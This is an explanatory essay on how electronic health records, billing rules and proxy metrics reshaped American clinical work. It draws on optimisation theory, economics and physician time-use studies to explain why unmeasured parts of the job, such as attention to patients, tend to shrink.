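# What Drops Out of an Objective When Work Is Rebuilt Around Automated Components: The Case of Electronic Health Records

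## What changed when patient records moved from paper to computers?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the computer system clinicians use to read and write patient records, order drugs and tests, and assemble most of the information the billing office needs. Nearly every hospital in the United States now has one, but in 2008 fewer than one in ten had even a basic version, and more than nine in ten still kept at least some of their charts on paper.

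Before a machine can take part in a job, somebody has to write down what the job consists of. People then tend to record, pay for and improve the parts that were written down, and the other parts can shrink without anyone deciding that they should. This can happen in any line of work, and the switch from paper to electronic patient records is a large, well-documented case.

### The paper chart and its readers

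Oxman (2025), in *Promises and Perils of Electronic Health Records*, traces the chart to the 19th century, when doctors wrote their observations by hand at the bedside to record the history of a case and tell other clinicians about it. Chen, Leung and Bajra (2026), in *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes*, put the doctor's own use of the note first. That purpose sounds minor but probably isn't. The note reminded the doctor what she had found and what she had been thinking, and writing it helped her work out what she thought. Teachers relied on this, because a trainee who has to write out why she suspects heart failure has to have a reason.

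Paper charts had no standard organisation. Anna Cole Crosbie, an anthropologist writing in Anthropology News in 2026, describes doctors arranging them by date, type of document or author, as they preferred. In 1968 the physician Lawrence Weed proposed the problem-oriented medical record as a remedy. It organised the chart around a list of the patient's problems, and each note had four parts: what the patient reports, what the doctor observes, how the doctor interprets this, and the plan. Medical schools soon taught the format, and EHR makers later built a version of it into their software.

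Meanwhile, more people began to use the chart for purposes of their own. Malpractice suits gave lawyers a reason to read it and brought the rule of thumb that undocumented care did not happen. Coders read charts for diagnoses that the hospital can bill, compliance officers check them against regulations, and researchers use them as data. Insurers that base part of their payments on performance need counts of who received which treatment. Chen and colleagues argue in an editorial, not a study, that these added uses make charting a burden, and that the burden is not inherent in keeping a chart.

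A colleague who cannot follow a note can telephone the doctor who wrote it. Newer readers, such as a claims reviewer or a researcher with forty thousand charts, have only the record, so they cannot learn what it leaves out.

### From pages to fields

*National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* gives the working definition of a basic hospital system used by ONC, the federal office that tracks health technology. Such a system includes patient demographics, doctors' notes, nursing assessments, a problem list, a medication list, discharge summaries, advance directives (the patient's wishes about future treatment), medication orders, and a way to view laboratory and imaging results.

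Notes are still mostly free text. Clinicians often start from a template with headings and stock phrases, and some now let an AI scribe, software that listens to the visit, write the first draft. They type orders for drugs and tests into a part of the system called order entry. The system shows warnings, called alerts, when, for example, a new order conflicts with an allergy on file. It also sends diagnoses and procedures to billing as codes.

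People had to start recording information in codes and fields because the record software of the 2000s could store a paragraph but do very little with it. For an allergy alert to fire, somebody has to enter the allergy in the allergy field, as an item from a standard list. Typing "Came out in a rash after penicillin as a child" halfway down a note doesn't trigger the alert. Similarly, a prescription became a drug, a dose and a frequency, each in its own box. A diagnosis became a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and the end of an illness became a click that marks the entry as resolved.

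Cole Crosbie asked a physician to make up a chart for an imaginary new patient. The problem list includes "other seizures", "headache, unspecified", "other fatigue" and chronic fatigue syndrome, each with its code and date of onset. The next doctor cannot tell from the list what kind of seizure the patient had. If anyone recorded that, it is in the free-text notes, which are harder to share and search. Because the chart is invented, it illustrates the format but is not evidence of how often the format causes problems.

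Reasons fit into fields even less well than descriptions do. In most EHRs, a doctor can link a drug to the problem it treats, but Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol (2019), in *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, point out that the link does not capture why she chose that drug over another. Paper records had no box for this reason either, but alerts, bills and quality scores now draw on the structured part of the electronic record, so they don't take the reason into account.

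### Paying hospitals to switch

Computerised records and order entry existed before the law that spread them. Intermountain Healthcare, Partners HealthCare and the Veterans Health Administration built and ran their own systems, and Colicchio and colleagues credit such organisations with most of the field's innovations. Adoption was slow elsewhere. In 2008, according to ONC's *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026), 7% of hospitals documented care entirely on computers and another 69% did so in part.

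In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of an economic stimulus. The act offered money to hospitals and doctors who could show "meaningful use" of an EHR certified to meet federal requirements for functions and security. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, set up the payment programmes in 2011. To qualify, a hospital had to meet numerical thresholds, many of them about entering data. In the first stage, for example, it had to record smoking status in structured form for more than half of its patients aged 13 or over.

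CMS's *March 2018 EHR Incentive Program Active Registrations* (2018) puts total incentive payments to that date at $38.05 billion, of which $21.7 billion went to about 5,000 hospitals. Hospitals that are not meaningful users still face a penalty. They receive only a fraction of the yearly increase in Medicare's rates, as explained in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System*, revised in November 2025 by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. The hospital program also continues, and CMS (2026) now calls it the Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program.

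Hospital adoption of "basic" electronic health records (EHRs) rose extremely fast, from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. The figures people usually quote, 28% in 2011 and 96% in 2021, come from an ONC series that changed definitions. ONC counted hospitals with a "basic" EHR up to 2013 and those with a "certified" one from 2014, so the series jumps from 59% to 97% in a single year, too large a rise to reflect adoption alone. Doctors' offices adopted EHRs more slowly, but reached 91% in 2024, according to ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026). ONC has stopped counting hospital adoption and describes its *Non-Federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008–2024* as its final formal report on the subject.

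Colicchio and colleagues think the speed of adoption did some damage. Tight certification deadlines favoured large vendors, and by 2017 three companies held 66% of the market for acute care hospitals. Hospitals bought these systems before anyone had fixed well-known faults, such as poor usability. The article is a viewpoint based on the authors' own experience of big installations and a selection of studies, but the incentive it describes is plausible, because hospitals with a deadline and a subsidy had reason to buy whatever qualified.

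### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

American payment rules matter here because insurers mostly pay according to what the record contains.

A doctor bills an ordinary office visit at a level that she selects from the evaluation and management (E/M) codes. There are five levels for a patient she already knows. Since 2021, the level has depended on either the time she spent on the visit that day or the complexity of her decisions. Complexity depends on the number and seriousness of the problems, the information she had to review, and the risk of the treatment. Thirty minutes, or decisions of moderate complexity, will support level four. Before 2021, the level also depended on how much history and examination the note contained. The insurer doesn't see the visit, so it reads the note if it wants to check the level.

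Medicare pays for hospital stays differently, with a fixed amount for each stay that in most cases doesn't depend on its length. Hospital staff code a principal diagnosis, which is the main reason for the stay, and up to 24 secondary diagnoses, which are other conditions the patient arrived with or developed there. These diagnoses and any procedures determine the stay's diagnosis-related group (DRG). MedPAC counts 772 DRGs for fiscal 2026. Each has a weight that reflects how much such patients usually cost to treat, and Medicare multiplies this weight by a base rate adjusted for local wages. The operating base rate for fiscal 2027 is $6,848.98, according to IHA's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, a hospital association's digest of the rules. A stay in a group with a weight of 1.5 therefore brings in about $10,270 before local adjustments and extra payments.

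A secondary diagnosis can more than double what Medicare pays a hospital for a pneumonia stay. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2021) gives the rates for fiscal 2019. Medicare paid $4,175 for a pneumonia patient with no complication, $5,691 for one with a minor complication, and $8,505 for one with a major complication, such as acute respiratory failure. Recording high blood pressure did not raise the payment, because Medicare does not treat it as a complication. The most serious secondary diagnosis generally sets the payment level for the whole stay, so adding one diagnosis to the record can raise the payment by $4,330. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v43.0 Definitions Manual* (2025) lists the same three pneumonia groups.

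The design has a legitimate purpose. Patients with respiratory failure cost more to treat, and a flat rate would put the hospitals that took them at a financial disadvantage.

Risk adjustment applies the same idea to whole populations. Many older Americans get their Medicare coverage through private insurers. The government pays these insurers a monthly sum for each member, and pays more for members whose records from the previous year contain certain diagnoses. A chronic illness that nobody recorded that year doesn't increase the payment, even if the doctor knows about it.

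A written diagnosis is used both to inform the next doctor and to claim payment, and its use in billing has affected what clinicians write.

### What the change brought

People had good reasons to replace paper records. Handwriting can be illegible, and a paper chart can only be in one building at a time. It also can't automatically alert a doctor that two drugs interact.

Computers solved the first two problems almost automatically, because typed text is legible and a clinician with a login can open the record from anywhere. By 2024, 99% of hospitals also let patients view their health information and 95% let them read their clinical notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*. Kenan Institute's *AI Integration and Its Impact on Clinical Labor* lists better coordination between clinics and safer prescribing as further benefits.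 Oxman has many complaints about electronic records but calls the ease of sharing them a boon for clinical research.

Drug checks are a less certain gain, because an alert only helps if the prescriber heeds it, and Colicchio and colleagues note that clinicians frequently ignore alerts when the system produces too many. Reviews of health technology before the HITECH Act found mostly good results, as did the first systematic review after it, though 19% of the studies in that later review found no significant effect. Colicchio and colleagues suspect that studies with bad results went unpublished, and they criticise the earlier research for relying on short before-and-after comparisons. None of these critics proposes going back to paper. It seems that the conveniences are real but their effect on patients' health is harder to establish.

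### Four terms and one visit

A few terms need defining, and Cole Crosbie's imaginary patient can help explain them. In a 20-minute visit, her doctor should find out what kind of seizure she had, how her chronic fatigue began, and whether her headaches and tiredness are part of it. The doctor should also mark an old sore throat as resolved and order blood tests.

The *objective* of the visit is what the people and systems involved actually steer it towards, even if that differs from the stated purpose of helping the patient. To learn the objective, one would have to watch how the 20 minutes are spent and what the clinic notices when the visit goes badly.

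Suppose the clinic's manager cannot observe good care directly, so she tracks the share of visits after which the problem list is up to date. That share is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for good care. It is a sensible proxy because a current list helps the next doctor.

Working out whether the headaches and the fatigue are one illness is an *omitted attribute*, something people value that the proxy does not include. The doctor can mark the sore throat as resolved, leave "headache, unspecified" unchanged, and still get a full score.

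*Objective drift* happens when the aim of a piece of work changes gradually without anyone deciding to change it. In the first year, the doctors talk to their patients and tidy the list afterwards. Then new colleagues arrive who have never worked without the monthly score. Somebody trying to help redesigns the template so that the list opens first. Five years on, the visit begins with the list, and the conversation about the headaches gets whatever time remains. If the manager had announced at the start that she would trade conversation for tidier lists, the doctors could have argued with her decision, but drift happens without an announcement. Shorter conversations alone would not prove that drift had occurred, because the clinic might have lost a doctor and shortened everyone's appointments.

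## Why does whatever is left out of a specification tend to shrink?

The imaginary clinic's conversations got shorter because they shared 20 minutes with the problem list. If an organisation with a fixed amount of time pushes hard on some of the things it values, the extra time has to come from the things it isn't pushing on. A theorem helps to establish how bad the loss can get and which assumptions have to hold, though the basic point seems clear without one.

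### A model with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is about AI systems with incomplete goals, but its mathematics does not require the optimiser to be a machine. It models a person who cares about L attributes of the world. Her utility, U, increases with each attribute, but limited resources prevent her from having as much as she likes of everything. A constraint function, C, represents this limit. It also increases with each attribute, and only states where C is zero or less are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value.

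The person gives an optimiser the work and a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The optimiser raises the proxy step by step, within the budget, until it can go no higher. The other attributes don't enter into the calculation.

Theorem 1 covers the case where this process settles at a final state. In that state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

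Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state may not be a bad one. If the floor under an omitted attribute is high enough, little harm is done when the attribute falls to it. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the harm is serious. It considers the set of all feasible states with utility of at least u, and requires this set to be compact for every u. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any u, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below. If it fails, there is at least one proxy that an optimiser can pursue to the limit without this result.

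The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and some technical conditions are met, Theorem 2 applies. A lot of work has diminishing returns. For example, the first five minutes of a conversation with a patient are worth more than minutes 40 to 45.

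### The clinic in numbers

Suppose a clinic values four things: billing completeness (a), order traceability, meaning that staff can find out who ordered what (b), attention to the patient (c), and informal talk among the team (d). Their total value is U = a + b + c + d, where none of the four can be negative and their squares must add up to 100. Because of the squares, each further unit uses up more of the 100 than the last. Raising something from 3 to 4 uses 7, and raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. The arithmetic comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website that recommends content, where the proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement but not diversity or the well-being of the community.

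The clinic's manager can count complete bills and traceable orders, so her proxy is a + b. For simplicity, let a and b both equal t, with what is left split equally between c and d, so each is √(50 − t²). As the clinic raises its proxy, t rises.

| t | Proxy, a + b | Left out, c + d | Total value, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.4 | 12.8 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
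| 7 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 |

Suppose the clinic starts at t = 3, with patchy bills and orders that are hard to trace. At that point, another unit of billing takes away only about half a unit of attention, so the clinic benefits from the trade and keeps making it until t = 5. A consultant who evaluated the project then would correctly report success, since the proxy would have risen from 6 to 10 and the clinic would actually be better.

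After t = 5, each additional unit of billing displaces more than one unit of attention. The rate is 1.6 units at t = 6 and 7 units at t = 7. By t = 6.4, total value is back where it started, so a before-and-after comparison would find no change in it, although attention and talk have fallen by more than half. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14 points, from 14.0 to 14.14, eliminates what remains of both.

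The manager sees only the proxy column, which rises throughout. She has good reason to trust it, because the early evaluation found that the clinic improved when the proxy did. The bills are in fact complete and the orders traceable, so the proxy hasn't lost its meaning, as measures can when people are paid to move them. The problem is that improving the bills and orders now takes more away from the clinic's other work than it adds.

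Rewarding a different pair of attributes wouldn't have solved her problem. If she had rewarded only attention and team talk, the clinic would have had excellent conversations but no income. In the recommendation example, too, the total eventually falls whichever two attributes are in the proxy.

The clinic's loss is fairly mild because the floors are at zero and U gives the last unit of attention no more weight than any other. It ends at 14.1, whereas the loss in Theorem 2 is unlimited. In a real clinic, the last unit of attention might be the one in which the doctor notices a stroke. How bad it is to reach the floor depends on the job and can't be derived from a theorem.

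### Changing the proxy along the way

The pessimistic result depends on the proxy staying the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the case where the person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the optimiser off.

Letting a person update the proxy helps very little without further assumptions. An optimiser might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, as when a form takes ten minutes of every visit and makes the bills slightly tidier. Against the worst such optimiser, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Theorem 3 therefore assumes that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces the omitted attributes only as much as the gain in the proxy requires. The theorem shows that if the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, increases in the proxy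 also increase true utility, at least near the current state. A person who keeps updating the proxy can accumulate these small improvements, provided that the world doesn't change too much between updates.

In the clinic at t = 3, a point of budget adds about 0.17 units of billing but only 0.08 units of attention, so a + b is the right proxy. At t = 5, it adds 0.10 units of either. The manager should stop there, and if the clinic has already gone further, she should start rewarding attention and team talk. To do this, she needs to know roughly how much attention and talk there is and what they are worth, but she chose her proxy because she couldn't easily measure them. She only needs to check occasionally, which takes much less work than scoring every visit.

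Fixed proxies remain common in AI itself. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a survey of image generators, Yan and Cheng (2026) find that existing methods usually combine goals such as realism and diversity with fixed weights. A system may then keep improving one quality at the expense of another that matters more to the user at the time.

### People under the same pressure

Employees are not optimisers in this strict sense. They get tired, and many of them care about their work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, allowed for both and still found the same tendency. In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and how burdensome she finds the work depends only on the total. Up to a point, she works willingly without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she is happy to follow her employer's wishes. A bonus for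 one task changes this, because an hour spent on anything else now costs her money.

Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the help he gives with decisions. Suppose the job is worth nothing to her if he neglects those things entirely. Then the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk, because any bonus, however small, would draw all his effort towards the schedule. This extreme result depends on the assumption that effort moves freely between tasks. It is easier to believe the more general conclusion that the harder it is to measure the other tasks competing for a worker's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding the easily measured one.

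The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about contracts, not directly about neglected tasks. Makers of electronic components tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when each person's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no incentive pay, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales. We would expect both patterns if employers worried about unmeasured work, but neither shows that this work would have suffered.

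American hospitals get strong rewards of this kind. Recording a major complication can raise the payment for a stay, while a paragraph explaining why the doctor doubts the diagnosis does not. But the money goes to the hospital, not the doctor, so its effect on her depends on how hard the hospital presses her to document.

Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A clinic could hire a clerk to complete the bills and leave the doctor to talk to the patient. But the clerk can bill only for what the doctor wrote down, so the doctor still faces some pressure to write notes with billing in mind.

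Managers noticed the problem long before economists modelled it. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a collection of cases in which an organisation wanted one thing and rewarded another. An updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

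Kerr blames two habits. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they tend to reward the parts of a job that are easy to see. He also offers a less charitable explanation that deserves to be taken seriously, which is that some managers are getting what they wanted all along. A manager who praises conversation in speeches but never asks about it may be content with tidy lists. In that case, her clinic's objective hasn't drifted, because it was never the one she announced.

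Kerr chose his cases to illustrate the folly, so they can't show how common it is. He grants that some people do a job well without being rewarded for it, but says their employer is then "only a fortunate bystander". *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to the literature that followed Kerr, criticises the obvious response, which is to measure the neglected thing and pay for it too. It objects to the habit of treating measurement and pay as enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants.

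### Where the omissions come from

Some omissions are deliberate. The clinic's manager knew that attention mattered but left it out because it was expensive to measure. Rebuilding a job for machines also produces omissions that nobody knows about.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A nurse, for example, may see from the doorway that a patient is getting worse but be unable to list the signs. The economist David Autor argues in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that this gap explains much of the history of computerisation. A conventional program needs explicit instructions, so programmers can't automate what people can't explain.

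Wladawsky-Berger (2014), summarizing Autor's argument, describes two ways around this. One is machine learning. The other, which Autor calls environmental control, is to simplify the surroundings until the machine can operate in them. A discussion of the same argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) uses Amazon's Kiva warehouse robots as an example. The surroundings in a warehouse are mostly floors and shelves, but in a clinic they include people's work, so simplifying them means changing that work.

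The computer scientist Philip Agre studied how this happens. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), he used the word *capture* to mean reorganising an activity so that computers can track it as it happens. *Changing Places* (2001) divides the process into five stages, which are easiest to follow in his example of a library.

An analyst first breaks the library's work down into basic units: patrons, books, borrowing a book, returning it, declaring it missing. The analyst then works out which sequences of actions the library permits. The library makes people follow those sequences, for instance by putting a theft detector and a guard at the door, and attaches bar codes to the books so that the computer can register each step. Finally, as the records accumulate, people use them for other purposes, including quality control and judging staff performance.

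Work left out of a description shrinks only when someone starts using the description to guide decisions. The omission happens at the beginning, when the analyst's list has no unit for a librarian asking after an elderly borrower because he looks unwell. At first this is harmless, since she can go on asking. It starts to matter at the final stage, when the library judges her by records that were designed to keep track of books.

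People still have to decide what machine learning software should predict or produce, even when it can follow ordinary speech and doesn't need a doctor to speak in codes. That decision can lose things too. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a company's data science team, watching how it turned broad business goals into problems that a model could solve. The team had a good deal of discretion, including over what to predict and which proxies to use. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of the same kind of choice, describes how a team kept revising its task as it learned what data it had and which outcomes it could predict.

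Suppose a hospital asks its data team to identify patients who need a longer conversation. The hospital has no record of who needed one, but it does record missed appointments, which a model can predict quite well. Somebody points out that patients who miss appointments often have complicated lives, so perhaps this is close enough. Two months later everyone calls the project the missed-appointments model. Each step was reasonable, and nobody decided to give up on the conversations. Passi and Barocas studied one company's data team, which is thin evidence for how often this happens, but the pressures they describe don't seem peculiar to that company.

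### Three routes of loss

When people rebuild a job, a valuable part of it can disappear because nobody specified it, because the new system made it harder to do, or because it was a by-product of a step that no longer exists. These causes need different remedies.

Team talk is an attribute that nobody in the imaginary clinic specified. It has no field in the record and no line in the budget, and it shrinks as the clinic optimizes harder for billing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of loss, which would probably be gradual. The first step in fixing it is to find out that the attribute exists, probably by asking the people who do the work.

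An attribute can also become harder to provide even though everyone knows about it. With a coded problem list, for example, a doctor can still record what kind of seizure a patient had, but she has to open a separate note. Agre mentions a similar difficulty with software that records the reasons behind engineers' design decisions. If engineers have to enter the reasons in very small pieces, the design work slows down, and the records may take more effort than they are worth. In the model, this changes the constraint C, not the proxy. This kind of loss should show up soon after the switch, and it may shrink as people learn the system or the vendor fixes the screen. Adding another required field would probably make it worse.

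By-products are easier to overlook. Imagine a hospital where doctors had to walk to the ward to read the only copy of a chart, and usually talked to the nurse while they were there. Once the chart is on every screen, the doctors stop walking to the ward and the talks stop too, though nobody chose to give them up for better billing. Giving doctors more free time won't bring the talks back, because they still have no particular reason to go to the ward. The hospital would have to create a new occasion, such as a short daily meeting, which would appear in the budget as a cost even though the walk never did.

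Both causes can be present in a real case. If nurses and doctors talk less after a hospital computerises, it may be because they no longer make the walk that led them to talk, because everyone is busier with documentation, or both. Timing can help distinguish the causes, since a by-product should vanish on roughly the day the step that produced it is removed, while crowding out by other work takes longer.

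### When nothing need be lost

All of this assumes a binding budget. If a computer saves the staff an hour a day of hunting for charts, they can complete the bills and still have more time for patients. Suppose that better software raises the imaginary clinic's budget from 100 to 144. The clinic could now have 6 units of each attribute, which raises the best possible total from 20 to 24. But if it maximises a + b completely, its total falls to 17. The extra resources help and postpone the loss, but they don't prevent it if the clinic keeps pushing the proxy higher.

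The argument also fails where attributes rise together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. That is false if a doctor must listen carefully to record the right diagnoses, because less listening would then make accurate billing harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise conclude that when doing one task makes another easier, there is more reason to pay for the one that can be measured. Wladawsky-Berger quotes Autor as saying that computerisation generally complements the tasks it cannot replace. If so, a machine that takes over the paperwork should make a doctor's conversations with patients more valuable, though the clinic still has to let her have them.

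An organisation may also not optimise very hard. The theorems are about where full optimisation leads, and a manager who glances at her figures twice a year might never get the clinic past t = 5.

Finally, the organisation can enforce a minimum. If the imaginary clinic, with its original budget of 100, insists on at least 4 units each of attention and team talk, then maximising a + b gives a total of 19.7, very close to the best it could do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter rule that holds every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. They admit that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. Even when an attribute is known, somebody has to check that the minimum is met, and it is tempting to check something easier. For example, the clinic can require every visit to last 20 minutes, but the doctor can still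 spend all 20 looking at a screen.

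## Did clinicians' attention move from the patient to the screen?

American doctors now spend at least as much of the working day on patient records as with patients, and many finish the records at home in the evening. It is less clear how much of this computers caused. None of the large timing studies followed doctors through the switch from paper, so they measure only how doctors spend their time now, and other evidence is needed to establish how they spent it before.

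### How doctors spend the day

*Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known figures. Observers followed 57 physicians in four specialties for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on the EHR and other desk work. Twenty-one also kept diaries, reporting another one to two hours of work each night, mostly on the EHR. The practices were high-performing and had chosen to take part, so others may differ.

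The 27% excludes some of the time doctors spent in the examination room with patients. While there, they gave 52.9% of their time to the patient and 37.0% to the EHR and desk work. These figures imply that they were in the room for up to about half of the office day (27.0 divided by 0.529).

Observers are expensive, and doctors may behave differently when someone is watching. In *Electronic Health Record Logs Indicate That Physicians Split Time Evenly*, Tai-Seale, Olson and colleagues (2017) instead used the audit log, a time-stamped record of every action in the system. They analysed 31 million blocks of time from 471 primary care physicians in one health system between 2011 and 2014. They measured each visit from the first to the last action on the patient's record at the examination room computer, which gave visit lengths two or three minutes shorter than direct observation and audio recordings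 did. On average, the doctors logged 3.08 hours a day on visits and 3.17 hours on "desktop medicine", which includes notes, messages, prescription refills and test results. This split looks more even than what Sinsky and colleagues found, but typing in the examination room counts as part of the visit here, so the two studies may not disagree by much.

For *Tethered to the EHR* (2017), Arndt, Beasley and colleagues took three years of logs from 142 family physicians in Wisconsin and had a medical student observe 14 physicians for 63 hours as a check. A full-time doctor spent 355 minutes a day in the EHR, including 86 minutes outside clinic hours. Only 40 of the 142 worked full-time or nearly so, and the researchers scaled up the others' hours. Logs also can't show whether a doctor with an open record is reading it or examining the patient, so the researchers stopped counting time after 90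 seconds without activity.

Hospital doctors spend even less of their time with patients. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, 2026) reports on 20 emergency physicians at one urban hospital, each observed for one shift in 2019. The median doctor spent 34.1% of the shift on the computer and 26.9% with patients, and another 1.3 hours on the EHR after the shift. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside their rooms and counted all the doctor's time inside as patient care, so the 26.9% may include some typing. The share of time with patients was lower still for interns, who are doctors in their first year of training. I.M. Matters (2019) describes a study that observed 80 interns for 2,173 hours in 2016. They spent 13% of their time directly caring for patients and 43% on records and documentation.

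Screen time kept growing long after the switch. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that desktop work took about 20 minutes a day longer in 2014 than in 2011. Visits took 7 to 10 minutes a day less in 2012 and 2013, but they report no such drop for 2014. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (*More Tethered to the EHR*, 2024) followed 141 primary care physicians in Wisconsin from 2019 to 2023. The physicians' EHR time per eight hours of appointments rose by 28 minutes, to about six and a half hours. Time on orders rose by 59%, inbox time by 24%, and time on notes by only 2%.

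National data are consistent with this. *EHR workload surge persists post COVID-19* (epocrates, 2025), a summary of a study of 280,712 physicians, reports that primary care physicians' EHR time rose from 10.6 hours a week in 2019 to 11.3 in 2022. These totals are much lower than the Wisconsin ones, probably because many of the doctors see patients for only part of the week and their hours weren't scaled up to a full clinical week.

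When doctors see fewer patients, their screen work falls by a smaller proportion. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) compares 772 doctors who cut their monthly visits by at least 10% with 16,477 who did not, using data from 2019 to 2022. After a year, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% relative to the second group's, but their EHR time had fallen by only 21.2%. The first group's patients had also become more complex, which may explain part of the difference.

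### Where doctors look

Video is a better measure of attention than time in the room, which is a poor one. *More screen time, less face time* (2014) compares 40 visits with paper charts and 40 with EHRs, involving eight experienced family physicians. The physicians looked at the record for 22.1% of the visit when it was on paper and 35.2% when it was on a screen. The share of time they spent looking at the patient fell from 52.6% to 45.6%.

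In a 20-minute visit, that means the doctor looks at the patient for about a minute and a half less. The loss is real but smaller than complaints about screens suggest. About half of the extra time on the record came from looking at the patient less. Eight doctors are too few to determine the size of the effect.

Northwestern University's *Do doctors spend too much time looking at computer screen* (2014) reports on a study of 100 filmed visits with EHRs, in which patients, too, almost always looked at the computer, even if they couldn't see or understand what was on it. *Digital technology in medical visits*, a review of research on doctors' communication, describes a "dilemma of attention" in general practice, where prompts and alerts appear while the patient is talking. A paper chart can also distract a doctor, but she doesn't have to respond to a prompt before turning the page.

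Clinicians differ a lot in how much of a visit they spend on the EHR. *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians* covers 23 clinicians at the government-run Veterans Health Administration. Some spent nearly 20% of an in-person visit on the EHR and others more than 50%. Some of that range must reflect differences among their patients, but habit and skill probably matter too.

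Clinicians notice the problem more than patients do. In a survey of 59 clinicians and 1,000 patients, 79.1% of the clinicians felt that they made less eye contact when using the EHR, and 53.5% felt that they listened less carefully. Patients mostly disagreed, according to Medical Xpress' *Clinicians perceive electronic health records as a barrier to patient engagement* (2022). This is somewhat reassuring, but the patients answered after their appointments in 2018, as *Use of the Electronic Health Record During Clinical Encounters* explains. By then, many of them may not have had a recent visit without a computer to compare with, and patients can't easily tell what their doctors failed to hear.

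In a 2008 essay, the physician Abraham Verghese named this worry the "iPatient", meaning the patient as she appears in the record. The essay, excerpted in KevinMD's *iPatients and the demise of the bedside physical exam* (2008), describes hospital interns who meet the iPatient long before they see the real one. By then, the emergency department has already scanned, tested and diagnosed her, and her blood counts go up and down on a screen. *EHRs, iPatients, and Clinician Well-Being* (Ho, Dulas and colleagues, 2025) quotes Verghese as saying that "The iPatient is getting wonderful care all across America", while the real patient wonders where everyone is.

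This is one doctor's impression, but it raises a problem for anyone who manages a hospital by its data. Proxies drawn from the record measure the iPatient's care. A patient's record may look excellent if the staff order every recommended test but nobody explains the results to her.

### Before the computers

Doctors worried about losing time with patients even when most still used paper records, but national data from the time didn't support this worry. Gottschalk and Flocke (2005), in *Time Spent in Face-to-Face Patient Care and Work Outside the Examination Room*, cite a government survey in which primary care visits grew longer between 1988 and 1998. They also timed 11 physicians and concluded that nearly half of the workday already went to activities outside the examination room, mainly follow-up and documentation for patients who weren't there.

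That is close to what the observations by Sinsky and colleagues imply for doctors a decade later, who spent about half of the office day, or somewhat more, outside the exam room. The samples are small and the specialties differ, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, it is evidence against the idea that doctors spent most of the day with patients before computers. There is better evidence that doctors look at the record more during the visit and that screen work has grown since.

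Visits may also have kept their length because doctors see fewer patients. *Physician Activities During Time Out of the Examination Room* (2005) found that 27 family physicians in Ohio saw an average of 20.1 patients in an office day of just over eight hours in 2000. The primary care physicians in *More Tethered to the EHR* saw 15.4 per eight hours of appointments in 2019–20. The two studies covered different doctors, states and patients, so the comparison is only weak evidence. If the explanation is right, some of the harm fell on people who couldn't get an appointment, and studies of what happens during visits would not detect it.

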